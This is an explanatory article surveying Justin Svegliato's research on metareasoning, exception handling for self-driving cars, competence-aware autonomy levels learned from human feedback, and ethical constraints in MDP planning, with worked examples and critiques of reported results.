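# Justin Svegliato's research on metareasoning for safe and reliable autonomous systems

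## Deciding when to stop planning: the starting point, 2018 to 2022

Justin Svegliato is an artificial intelligence researcher who works on decision-making in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars and mobile robots. Svegliato did a PhD under Shlomo Zilberstein at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and defended the dissertation in October 2021. The next month, Svegliato moved to the University of California, Berkeley, to work with Stuart Russell, and in July 2024 joined Microsoft as a senior research scientist.

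Most of the work described here concerns metareasoning, which is a system's reasoning about its own reasoning. The system monitors its planning and acting, and decides when to continue, stop or change them. Zilberstein's group explains the need for this on UMass Amherst's *Research* page. In most practical settings, a machine has too little knowledge or computing power to find the best action, so it has to settle for an approximate one and decide how much thinking to put into it. Svegliato's earliest papers on metareasoning address a narrow version of that decision, which is whether a system that already has a usable plan should act on it now or let the planner keep running.

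### A car at a junction

A Markov decision process (MDP) can model a problem such as a self-driving car crossing a junction. The states are the situations that can arise, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the other traffic. The actions are what the car can do, such as wait, creep forward or cross. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to another state, and rewards assign a number to each outcome, such as a small penalty for every second of delay and a very large one for a collision. What happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there, and the system always knows its state. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and planning means computing a policy that earns a high total reward on average.

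If a parked van hides part of the side road, the car can no longer see whether a cyclist is coming. The right model is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the system must infer its state from noisy observations. Its belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states. Suppose the car starts with a belief of 20% that a cyclist is behind the van, then creeps forward and detects no cyclist. If its sensor misses one cyclist in ten and never raises a false alarm, the belief falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4%. A POMDP policy maps beliefs to actions. For example, the car might cross if the chance of a cyclist is below 1% and otherwise keep creeping forward. The stopping problem requires little beyond the MDP, but beliefs matter more in Svegliato's later work on exception handlers.

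### What an answer is worth, less the time it took

A realistic junction has vastly more states than this one, and the best policy may take longer to find than the traffic allows. Many planners are therefore anytime algorithms, which a system can interrupt at any moment for the best answer so far, and which return better answers the longer they run. The article that Svegliato's papers cite for the idea is one that Zilberstein published in 1996. Russell and Eric Wefald had set out principles of metareasoning five years earlier, and the stopping papers take from them the names of the two quantities to be balanced: the intrinsic value of an answer, which depends only on its quality *q*, and the cost of the time *t* spent on it. The net value is

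U(q, t) = U_I(q) − U_C(t),

and the system should stop where U is highest. An invented case, with intrinsic value equal to quality and a cost of 0.08 a step, looks like this:

| Planning step | Quality | Cost of time so far | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The fourth step still improves the plan, by 0.04, but costs twice that. The system should stop at step 3.

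A system at step 3 has not run step 4, so it has to decide whether to stop without seeing the fourth row and must estimate how much another step would improve the result. The established approach was to use a performance profile, a statistical model of how quality grows with time, which engineers compiled before deployment. In 2001, Eric Hansen and Zilberstein published a method that uses such a profile to compute when to stop, and it became the baseline for Svegliato's first experiments.

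In 2018, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein described the drawbacks of profiles in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*. Compiling a profile often requires solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, which can take days or weeks and may be infeasible for the hardest problems. The profile must be compiled again whenever the algorithm, the problem or the machine changes. Whoever chooses the samples has to guess which problems the system will meet. And because the profile is an average, it may describe the problem at hand rather badly.

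### Predicting quality during the run

Their replacement uses nothing but the run in progress. While the planner works, a second process checks on it about every tenth of a second and goes through five steps:

1. It reads the quality of the current answer and adds it to a history of all the qualities seen so far.
2. It fits a curve to that history. The curve has the form f(x) = θ₁·g(x + θ₂) + θ₃, where g is a function that climbs and then flattens, such as an arctangent or a logarithm, and the three θ values are free to move until the curve matches the history as closely as possible.
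3. It reads predicted qualities for the remaining time steps off the curve.
4. It finds the highest net value among those predictions and subtracts the net value of the current answer.
5. If the difference is positive, the planner continues. Otherwise the system interrupts it and acts.

The curve's general shape comes from the assumption that anytime algorithms bring diminishing returns. Everything else comes from the instance being solved, so no one has to compile a profile beforehand. Fitting the curve takes a few lines of code in a standard Python library.

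The paper also describes a myopic version, which in step 4 looks only at the next answer. This version stops too early when quality levels off before rising again. For example, if quality ran 0.50, 0.52, 0.80 and each step cost 0.08, the second step would add only 0.02 in quality, less than its cost. The myopic rule would therefore stop after the first step with a net value of 0.42, although continuing to the third would give 0.56.

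Svegliato and colleagues tested both versions on three standard optimisation problems: finding a short tour through a set of cities, scheduling jobs on machines, and assigning facilities to locations. On tours of 50 to 90 cities, the full version of online prediction lost 1.1% to 1.6% of the best achievable net value, and the full profile-based method lost 1.8% to 3.7%. The myopic versions lost 14% to 37% with online prediction and 34% to 57% with the profile. The differences on scheduling and assignment were in the same direction but smaller. A quick curve fit can beat a method that has been proved optimal because the proof assumes that the profile is an exact model of the algorithm, which it never is in practice.

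The widest gaps came from a simulated mobile robot planning paths through an office and two coal mines, where the online method scored 88, 88 and 87 against 79, 56 and 71. Quality here meant the safety of the path, measured by the probability of hitting an obstacle. The group then tested the method on a real robot in an office strewn with boxes. The robot avoided the boxes entirely when the cost of time was low, but drove dangerously between them when it was high. The method worked as designed in both cases, since it trades safety for speed at the rate the designer sets in the cost function. It does not check whether that rate is sensible.

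The assumed curve is another weak point. In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) argue that plan quality rarely rises smoothly in real planners. A motion planner may refine one route for a long time with little improvement, then find a way around the other side of an obstacle that is much better. A curve fitted to the period of little improvement does not predict that jump in quality.

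### Learning when to stop

Two years later, Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein dropped the curve in *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms* and treated stopping as its own MDP. Each state consists of the current quality and the time elapsed, and the two actions are stop and continue. The transition probabilities, which describe how quality will change if the planner keeps running, are unknown. The method is "model-free" because the system never builds an explicit model of them. The reward for continuing is the change in net value, and the reward for stopping is zero. In the example above, the rewards would be 0.42, 0.12, 0.02 and −0.04. Their sum up to any step is the net value at that step, so a policy that collects the most reward also stops at the best moment.

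The system learns that policy through reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Q-learning, one of the two methods tested, keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate a little towards the reward it just received plus the highest estimate for any action in the new state. The system usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but at the start of training it picks at random one time in ten so that it doesn't settle on a policy too early. The other method, SARSA, differs mainly in that its update uses the estimate for the action the system takes next instead of the highest estimate.

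How the estimates were stored turned out to matter a great deal. One variant kept a table with a separate entry for every state. Another used a Fourier basis, a weighted sum of smooth waves, so that experience in one state also informs its neighbours. These are the ranges of average loss in net value, over 100 test instances of each problem:

| Domain | Precompiled profile | Learned, table | Learned, Fourier basis |
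|---|---|---|---|
| City tours (6 problems) | 9.0–15.3% | 8.6–26.4% | 2.3–6.8% |
| Job scheduling (3) | 2.5–5.5% | 14.4–18.3% | 1.4–2.8% |
| Facility assignment (3) | 4.3–7.1% | 3.4–4.4% | 0.4–1.2% |
| Robot paths (3) | 10.6–12.0% | 3.6–6.7% | 2.3–3.4% |

The Fourier versions beat the profile on all fifteen problems, though one of them did so by less than the margin of error on the smallest scheduling problem. The table versions did worse than the profile on scheduling and on nearly all the tours, so the improvement depended on combining learning with a suitable representation. The paper's discussion slightly overstates how often the baseline's loss exceeded 10%. It says this happened on most problems, but the results show it on seven of the fifteen.

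It is harder to tell whether the 2020 method improves on the 2018 one, because Svegliato and colleagues did not include the earlier curve fitting among their baselines. The percentages in the two papers are not comparable either. The profile-based method lost 1.8% on 50-city tours in the first paper and 11.4% in the second, which suggests that the test conditions were rather different. The two methods also require different preparation. Curve fitting works on the first problem a system meets, whereas the 2020 method trained on 5,000 random problems, starting from a policy as likely to stop as to continue. It could then adjust to a change in tour size within 1,000 further problems. A robot that learned this way on the job would make poor stopping decisions for some time. For safety-critical uses, Svegliato and colleagues suggest starting with a hand-designed policy.

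The paper also includes a proof of optimality, which holds only if quality and elapsed time contain everything relevant to the planner's future progress. The paper acknowledges that they may not and proposes adding features of the algorithm, the problem and the machine.

### Tuning the planner and simplifying the problem

*Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning* (2022), by Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues, built on that proposal. It gave the controller more information about the planner and let it change the planner's settings mid-run as well as stop it. The main example was anytime weighted A*, a search algorithm that ranks partial paths by g + w·h, where g is the cost of the path so far, h is an estimate of the remaining cost, and w is a weight of at least 1. A high weight tends to produce a solution quickly, while a low one tends to produce a better solution later. The controller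 could raise or lower w among six values from 1 to 5.

There were too many features to store the estimates in a table, so the group used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents them. Training took a few hours for each problem. The tests covered two kinds of sliding-tile puzzle, city tours, and navigation on a large grid, with 1,000 unseen instances of each and a deadline equivalent to one second. A controller that adjusted the weight but always ran to the deadline beat the best conventional setting on both puzzles and roughly equalled it on the tours and the grid. A controller that could also stop early beat it on all four problems. However, the conventional settings always ran to the deadline and so incurred the full penalty for time. Part of the second controller's advantage therefore comes from being able to stop early, and the experiment did not compare it with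 any of the methods from the 2018 or 2020 papers that could also do so.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied the same network design to RRT*, a motion planner that grows a tree of possible paths by sampling points on a map. The controller set how far each branch could grow and which part of the map to sample. After 1,000 samples, the average plan quality was about 0.73, compared with 0.62 for RRT* with a large fixed growth limit and 0.59 with a small one. The test had a deadline but no penalty for time used before it, so the result concerns only the tuning of the planner's settings.

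A system can also save time by planning on a simpler problem. State abstraction merges many states of an MDP into one, which speeds up planning but may discard details that matter. In *Solving Markov Decision Processes with Partial State Abstractions* (2021), Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues proposed compressing some regions and keeping others in full. The car might treat a kilometre of empty road as a single state while tracking every metre of the junction. Choosing what to keep again means trading quality against time. In *Selecting the Partial State Abstractions of MDPs* (2022), Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, including Russell, used deep reinforcement learning to make this choice, based on easily computed summaries of where the rewards lie and how the states connect. On one standard benchmark domain, the method outperformed several baselines and a strong hand-made rule.

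### Planning while acting

All of the stopping methods so far need a quality score that the controller can look up at any moment. A path's score might come from its length, but the score for a policy in an MDP is an expected cost over many possible futures, which takes time to compute. Budd and colleagues, at Oxford, built on the 2022 tuning work and removed this requirement. Their controller learns from experience how planning time, the planner's internal statistics and the difficulty of the problem relate to the eventual cost of acting. They compared it with a controller that evaluated the policy exactly at every check. These evaluations raised the cost of thinking by 50% to 100%, and the controller that used them learned to stop planning almost immediately.

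In this 2024 method, as in Svegliato's, planning ends when acting begins. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, instead let the controller choose at each step whether to plan a little more or take one action. Their motivating case is a robot in a radioactive building, which absorbs radiation while it stands still to plan. It does better to plan briefly, walk to a cleaner spot, and do most of its planning there. On 1,000 such test problems, a short-sighted controller that considered only one further planning step incurred 2.4 times as much cost above the theoretical minimum as their controller did, and the 2024 method incurred 2.9 times as much. In a second domain, an obstacle might block the shorter route to a finish line. The robot could make a rough plan, go and look, and plan the longer route only if it had to.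 There the short-sighted controller incurred 37% more excess cost than theirs, and the 2024 method 30% more.

The robot's model already included the obstacle as a possibility. Budd and colleagues assume that the model is otherwise perfect, as does most earlier work on metareasoning for planning, including the 2022 tuning paper. They call metareasoning with an uncertain model largely an open problem. In *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, Godara and Alemán (2024) extend the theory to agents that must learn the probabilities and rewards as they go, but apply it only to bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown payoffs.

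The methods control how long a system plans and how it searches, but they judge the result by the planner's own model. This is a serious restriction for a system in traffic. If a car's model doesn't include cyclists, its plan for a crossing can keep improving by that measure without ever accounting for a cyclist hidden behind a van.

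## Recovering from situations the planner was not built for, 2019 to 2022

In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (2019), Svegliato, Wray and colleagues add a second layer of decision-making above a self-driving car's ordinary planner. This layer deals with exceptions, which are situations that break one of the planner's assumptions, such as meeting a cyclist when the planner's model leaves cyclists out. It tracks the probability that an exception has occurred. When that probability is high enough, it suspends the planner and either starts an exception handler, a separate procedure built for that kind of exception, or hands control to a person.

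The argument for this design begins with the fact that every usable model leaves things out. Designers assume clear lane markings or moderate weather because otherwise they could not build or solve the model. When an assumption fails, the planner cannot compute a response because its model lacks the necessary information. For example, a planner whose states are junctions and whose actions are road segments has no action for getting round a parked lorry.

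Adding the exceptions to the route planner's model makes it too large. In the paper's example, describing one obstacle takes 40 states: five positions of the car relative to the obstacle, times two for whether the left lane is open, two for the right lane, and two for whether the obstacle is still blocking the road. A single model of 30 intersections and three types of obstacle must cover every combination, or 30 × 40³ = 1,920,000 states. It would also have to be a POMDP, because the type of obstacle is uncertain, and the best solvers of the time could not handle a POMDP of that size. Separate models need 30 states for the route, 40 for each of the three handlers and 16 for the layer that chooses among them, or 166 in all. The drawback of separating them is that the system handles only one exception at a time. Svegliato and colleagues left exceptions that occur together and affect each other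 to future work.

### A belief about what has gone wrong

The upper layer is itself a small POMDP. Part of its state is the exception, which the car cannot observe directly. There may be no obstacle, a static one that has stopped for good, a dynamic one that stops and goes like a rubbish truck, or an erratic one such as an animal. The rest of the state is how long the car has been waiting. Control then runs in a cycle:

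1. The controller holds a belief over the possible exceptions.
2. Its policy uses that belief to choose what runs next. The task process, here the route planner, runs for a fixed period, while a handler runs until it finishes.
3. The process returns a signal, such as success, failure, "an obstacle is blocking" or "the obstacle is moving".
4. The controller updates its belief in light of the signal.
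5. Control passes to the task process if the road is probably clear, to a handler if one type of obstacle is likely enough, or to the driver. The controller can also wait or edge forward to find out more.

To choose well, the controller has to predict what each process would do, but it doesn't need to know how the process works inside. Four profiles summarise each one:

- the transition profile gives the probability of each ordinary state afterwards (for the car, how long it will have waited);
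- the exception profile gives the probability of each exception afterwards, including none;
- the cost profile gives the expected cost of running the process;
- the indicator profile gives the probability of each signal it might return.

The controller multiplies the first two to get the chance of any combined outcome. An engineer can therefore add a handler by supplying its profiles, without rewriting the others. But the profiles have to be accurate, and the paper does not explain where the car's profiles came from. Svegliato and colleagues' 2018 objections to precompiled planner profiles could apply here too.

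An invented example shows how the car's belief about an obstacle affects its decision. Suppose that driving past the obstacle carries a penalty of 12 if it is static and 200 if it is erratic, since an erratic one may step into the car's path, and that calling the driver carries a penalty of 31. If the car is 70% confident that the obstacle is static, the expected penalty for passing is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 200 = 68.4, so the car should call the driver. At 95%, the expected penalty is 21.4, so the car should pass. The two options are equal at about 90%.

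A POMDP policy can also account for the value of observing before acting. Suppose the car starts with a 70% belief that the obstacle is static and can watch it for a moment at a cost of 4. A static obstacle never moves, while an erratic one has a 90% chance of moving in that time. If the obstacle stays still, the belief that it is static rises to about 96% and the car passes. If it moves, the car calls the driver. The average cost, including the observation, is 26.8, which is lower than the cost of calling the driver immediately.

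### Twelve obstacles on one route

The simulated test used a single route with three static obstacles, three dynamic, three erratic, and three of an unrecognised kind that only the driver could handle. Svegliato and colleagues added the automated handlers one by one:

| Available help | Share of time driven autonomously | Handovers | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 s |
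| Driver + static handler | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 s |
| Driver + static and dynamic handlers | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 s |
| Driver + all three handlers | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 s |

None of these versions had a collision or got stuck. A car with no help failed at all twelve obstacles, which is unsurprising because its route planner assumes an empty road.

Almost all the time saved comes from avoiding handovers. The paper gives 8.0 seconds for transferring control safely "to and from the driver", and the totals fit only if each direction takes that long, or 16 seconds per obstacle. Nine fewer handovers therefore save 144 of the 150.7 seconds. The remaining 6.7 seconds mean that the handlers were, on average, less than a second faster than the driver at each obstacle. A quicker handover would reduce the saving in route time, but the driver would still be interrupted less often. The paper does not report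 how often the controller mistook one type of obstacle for another, which is the error the belief is meant to manage.

Svegliato and colleagues also ran the complete system on a prototype car on a real road, where it met a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. The run demonstrated that the software could drive a vehicle past one obstacle of each type, but the paper gives no measurements from it.

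Nissan partly funded the work, and two of the authors, Kyle Hollins Wray and Stefan Witwicki, were at the company's Silicon Valley laboratory. *Introspective Autonomous Vehicle Operational Management* (Svegliato, Witwicki and colleagues, 2020) describes the same design in a patent application that Nissan, Renault and the University of Massachusetts filed in November 2018. Its claims cover a belief over a defined set of exceptions, an internal handler for the current exception if one exists, and outside assistance if none does. Another claim covers acting to reduce uncertainty when it exceeds a threshold. The patent database uspto.report lists the grant as number 10,649,453, dated 12 May 2020.

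### What the "robust" theorem covers

The 2019 paper includes a theorem that the car is "robust" in the narrow sense that, for any exception on the system's list, in any state, some automated handler is guaranteed to resolve it. The proof relies on the fact that a handler can always stop the car. Stopping avoids every collision, and the car can reach the other side once the obstacle no longer blocks the road. Each handler therefore has a policy that is certain to succeed.

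Both steps depend on assumptions that can fail in traffic. A handler's states include being halfway through a pass, and a car that stops there may be facing oncoming traffic. According to Svegliato's next paper on the manoeuvre, discussed below, stopping to wait for an answer is no longer safe once the car is in the oncoming lane. The second step assumes that the obstacle eventually clears, yet in the paper a static obstacle is one that stays put permanently, and waiting forever counts as a failure. The static handler's model gives the obstacle a low chance of clearing, and any chance above zero is mathematically sufficient, but this is little help to a car behind a lorry parked for the night. A proof for that case would have to show that a safe opportunity to pass eventually comes.

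The guarantee also covers only obstacles that the car can detect and identify. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the belief does not change and the route planner keeps driving. A detected obstacle can also be a problem if it fits no category. The car's list of exceptions has no entry for "unrecognised", and the paper does not explain what led the controller to call the driver for the three unrecognised obstacles in the test. Not all failures come from something on the road. Molnar (2024) points out in *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots* that a theoretically perfect path planner can fail because of how it interacts with a robot's perception and mapping.

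Robots still have difficulty detecting situations their planners were not built for. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) says the next challenge for robots that build their models as they go is to tell when a planning model has left out something consequential. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) notes that robots often cannot detect that they have misunderstood an instruction or misidentified an object, and so cannot ask for help.

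When the handlers do not cover a situation, the driver has to take over, and the 2019 paper simply assumes that the driver can cope. That may be reasonable when the car is stopped behind an obstacle, but at 50 km/h a car travels about 110 metres in the 8 seconds it takes to hand over control. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, notes that response time determines which failures a system can still correct.

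### Learning how much help to ask for

A full handover is the most expensive form of help, and often a person needs only to approve a manoeuvre or keep an eye on it. Connor Basich, also at UMass Amherst, led a line of work on choosing among these options, with Svegliato as a co-author. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, define a competence-aware system as one that learns from human feedback how much autonomy to use in each situation. Their main example has four levels:

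| Level | What happens | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | A person performs the action | None |
| 1: verified | The system asks first and acts only if the person agrees | Approval or disapproval |
| 2: supervised | The system acts while a person watches, ready to take over | Override or none |
| 3: unsupervised | The system acts alone | None |

The system plans with an MDP in which every action has a level of autonomy, such as "cross the road, supervised". The cost of a plan includes both the task and the person's effort. To predict that cost, the system estimates the probability of each kind of feedback from the person's past responses and revises its estimates as more come in. In a later simulation, manual control had a cost of 10 to the person, supervision had a cost of 1, and an override added a cost of 10 to the system. Leaving aside the cost of the manoeuvre, supervised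 driving with a 20% chance of an override has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, compared with 10 for manual control. Manual control has the lower expected cost only when the chance of an override is above 90%.

Unsupervised action requires no effort from the person, so a planner that minimises cost will usually choose it, but two restrictions limit when it can. Designers first specify which levels the system may use in each situation, with tighter limits where failure would be serious. The system can then move to a neighbouring level only with a person's permission, a rule called gated exploration in the paper. It tends to propose the levels with the lowest expected cost.

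"Competence" in these papers means the optimal level of autonomy for an action, given perfect knowledge of how the person would respond, so it depends on both the person and the robot. If the person underrates the robot, its competence is low however skilful it is. Too much trust is more worrying, because the person can approve a level the robot cannot handle, and the robot may then count as competent at that level. In the 2020 experiments, unsupervised action also produced no feedback, so the system could not learn from the person that the permission had been a mistake.

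Basich and colleagues prove that the system will eventually use its competence level everywhere, whatever its first guesses about the person. The result requires that:

- the person responds to the same situation in the same way, apart from a small rate of error;
- the pattern of responses does not change over time, or at least settles down;
- the system keeps encountering every combination of situation and action;
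- a chain of levels, each of which the person would permit, leads from the starting level to the best one.

"Eventually" here means in the limit of unlimited feedback. The journal version, *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022), by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, adds a property called level-safety, which holds if the system can use only levels that the person would allow. A system that starts level-safe stays level-safe under gated exploration, which follows almost directly from the definitions. Level-safety guarantees that the system has permission for what it does, but whether the action is physically safe depends on the person's judgement.

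### How quickly it learns

The first simulation was of a robot delivering packages on a campus. It had to get across roads and through doors whose colours meant different things in different buildings, and at first it could pass these obstacles only with the person's approval or by having the person do it. On a repeated delivery, the share of actions at each level changed as follows:

| Level | Start | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
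|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Asks first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By delivery 150, after about 275 pieces of feedback, the robot was using the best level in nearly all the states it could still reach under its policy. Across all states, the share leveled off at around 90% because the robot had stopped visiting the unreachable ones. When Basich and colleagues gave it random deliveries instead, the share approached 100% across all states by delivery 450, with about 375 pieces of feedback.

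The second simulation again used the car with an obstacle in its lane. The car reached the best level in almost 90% of states with fewer than 60 pieces of feedback, most of them in the first 20 attempts, and eventually passed the obstacle without supervision. It had rarely or never entered the remaining states. The convergence theorem rules this out by assuming that the system encounters everything repeatedly, but a real car can't practise every rare emergency often enough to learn whether it or a person should handle it.

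For the journal article, the group simulated a car driving around Amherst with feedback from people of varying reliability. All the versions reached the best level in every reachable state, but a person who responded correctly only 80% of the time had to give roughly twice as much feedback as one who was correct at least 90% of the time. The car also learned to route around the town centre and the university, where pedestrians and blocked views would have required more help.

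### When a person's answers look random

A person's responses may look random to a robot when they depend on something its model ignores. Suppose that a robot sees only "closed door", and its supervisor approves requests to open light doors but refuses requests to open heavy ones. If half of its requests are approved, the robot cannot tell which ones will be, and it may settle for asking every time. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) use such apparent randomness as a sign that the model lacks a feature.

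The method looks for situations where the system has plenty of feedback but still can't predict the response with confidence. It then searches the planner's unused sensor data for a feature, or a combination of features, that separates the responses. It tests the candidates on held-out feedback and adds the best one to the model. In the door example, adding size would split a 50% approval rate into 100% for light doors and 0% for heavy ones.

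The journal article's experiments tested this with simulated drivers who reacted to conditions such as weather, darkness or a queue of traffic behind. In the obstacle-passing task, the improved system needed fewer than 50 pieces of feedback to reach the best level in all or nearly all the states it visited. Without the added features, the car often settled on full human control even where it could have driven itself. However, the method can find only features that the sensors already record. It also assumes that the original model is correct wherever the person allows the system to act alone, so it improves the system's understanding of the person but does not repair a faulty model of the road.

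Data from real drivers gave the group some reason to think that missing features were a practical problem. The group compared overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype car with eleven features in the car's model. The patterns differed between the drivers, and most of the correlations were weak. Two exceeded 0.4 in magnitude, the larger being −0.549, although the article says that none did. The difference between the drivers shows that one model of the human will not fit everyone, but two drivers are too few to show how people in general behave.

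An override can also be hard to interpret. The article describes a driver who feels pressure from the vehicles behind and takes over from a car that is safely waiting for oncoming traffic. One of the simulated drivers was in a rush. The system treats such interventions as evidence of what the person will allow, and does not separately test whether the person was right. Asking for help can also introduce errors. In the experiments in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), rubbish-collecting robots without help tended to repeat failed actions, sometimes without noticing that they had dropped an object. With people on call, the robots could continue, but errors related to the requests for assistance led to collisions between robots and lost time.

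Competence-aware systems also require the current state to be known. If a car has only a belief about whether a cyclist is behind a van, it cannot determine which possibility the driver was responding to when overriding it. It is also unclear what the car's competence would mean when the right level of autonomy depends on whether the cyclist is there. The 2019 exception controller works entirely from such beliefs, so the learning method would have to be extended to beliefs before it could take over the controller's decisions about when to call a person. Basich and colleagues left that extension to future work.

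## Building ethical rules into planning as constraints, 2020 to 2025

In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) argue that the reward function should describe only the task, with ethical requirements in a separate constraint. An ethically compliant autonomous system does its task as well as it can under that constraint. For the car at the junction, whose reward function put delays and collisions on a single scale, a requirement to slow down near a school would be a constraint rather than another penalty on that scale. The idea first appeared in a two-page paper by the same researchers, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020). The 2021 paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at AAAI, a major AI conference, according to UMass Amherst.

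The argument against editing rewards is that small changes to a reward function can cause large changes in behaviour, and that a single score hides the trade-off between the task and the ethics. In an invented example, a car can drive past a park fast, which takes 100 seconds and carries an ethical penalty of 6 points, or slowly, which takes 140 seconds and carries no penalty. To put the penalty into the reward function, the developer must decide how many seconds a point is worth. At 6.6 seconds a point, driving fast counts as 100 + 39.6 = 139.6 seconds, so the car always drives fast. At 6.7 seconds a point, it counts as 140.2 seconds, so the car always drives slowly. A realistic model has many such tipping points, and the developer rarely knows where they are.

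Setting the exchange rate also means judging how much delay pedestrians' safety is worth, and a developer can make that judgement without noticing. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett point out in a later survey, *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023), that a reward function converts all outcomes into the same unit, regardless of whom they affect. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a principled way to do this.

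### Three parts and one optimisation problem

An ethically compliant system consists of:

- a decision-making model of the task, such as an MDP with a map and travel times, which contains no ethics;
- an ethical context, which holds the information needed to judge behaviour, such as a list of forbidden states;
- a moral principle ρ, a test that takes a whole policy and classes it as moral or immoral in that context.

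The planner then solves

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π),

where π is a policy and V(π) is its value for the task. A developer can change the rule without touching the map, or the map without touching the rule. The planner also considers the whole sequence of actions. Svegliato and colleagues contrast this with an "ethical governor", a design that Ronald Arkin proposed in 2008, which checks each action just before the robot takes it. A governor may let a robot get into a position from which every available action is bad.

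The planner solves the problem by finding numbers μ(s, a), each giving the expected number of times the system will take action a in state s. A discount factor makes later occasions count for slightly less. The policy's value is the sum of each μ times the corresponding reward. Equations keep the numbers consistent, since a car can leave a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. These expressions are all linear, so a standard linear programming algorithm can find the best numbers. The policy then takes each action in a state with a probability equal to that action's share of the state's total μ.

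The moral principle adds another constraint on μ. In the park example, let f be the share of trips on which the car drives fast, and suppose the developer tolerates an expected penalty of at most 3. The planner minimises 100f + 140(1 − f) subject to 6f ≤ 3. The best policy drives fast half the time and averages 120 seconds, which is 20 seconds longer than the average without the rule. Svegliato and colleagues call this increase the price of morality, formally defined as the largest difference in value, over all states, between the best moral policy and the best policy with no moral constraint.

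Under this "moral" policy, the car still neglects its duty on half of all trips, each time with a penalty of twice the tolerance. The policy is allowed because the rule limits only the average penalty. If the developer also ruled out random choices, the car would have to drive slowly on every trip and would lose 40 seconds.

There is still a trade-off between time and safety. Each extra point of tolerance saves 6.7 seconds, the same rate at which the edited reward function switched from one behaviour to the other. The developer now chooses the limit and can see how much time it adds, instead of choosing an exchange rate and finding out later how the car behaves. This is an improvement when the developer knows what limit to set.

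Sometimes no policy satisfies the ethical constraints, for example because every route to the destination goes through a forbidden state. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise its developers to reconsider the moral implications. The developers may then extend the task model or relax the ethical context, if that is safe.

### Three theories in simplified form

The 2021 paper turns three ethical theories into constraints. Divine command theory holds that an act is right or wrong because a divine being commands or forbids it. The corresponding framework lists forbidden states and rules out any action that has any chance of leading to one, by setting the action's μ to zero. This rule is strict when outcomes are uncertain. For example, the 2020 paper's demonstration used a simulated library robot that occasionally slipped sideways. Under this framework, such a robot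 would never be allowed to travel alongside a forbidden square.

The philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties recognises several basic duties that can conflict, none of them absolute. The framework's version penalises the neglect of each duty and limits the expected total penalty, as in the park example. The library robot had duties to be quiet and to keep its distance from people. It took a longer path to respect them, which made it 15.2% worse at its task. The mathematics has a small flaw, because the principle as written adds up penalties at full weight but the linear constraint uses discounted counts. Neglecting a duty late in a trip therefore uses up less of the tolerance than neglecting it at the start, though the difference is slight when the discount factor is close to 1.

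Virtue ethics judges an act by whether a virtuous person would do it in a similar situation. The framework based on it uses recorded trajectories from moral exemplars and permits an action in a state only if an exemplar took that action there. A state that no exemplar visited has no permitted actions, so the system must avoid it.

Svegliato and colleagues released the software for their experiments as an open-source library, Morality.js. The example on the *morality* page of npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, marks three squares of a small grid as forbidden and obtains a policy with a single function call.

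### What the rules cost a simulated car

The main experiment had a simulated car make three trips across a city with streets, county roads and highways. On each road the car met light pedestrian traffic with 80% probability and heavy traffic otherwise, then chose to drive at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it. With no ethical framework, it took the shortest route at 10 mph over the limit. These are the prices of morality as percentages of that policy's value:

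| Framework | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | Also below the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars | Cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
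| Exemplars | Cautious, avoiding highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The cost increases, which range from 7.15% to 94.43%, depend heavily on the baseline. The unconstrained car always speeds, so obeying the speed limit alone raises the cost by 15% to 20%. The largest increase, on the second trip, came from requiring the car to stay off highways and away from the school and college.

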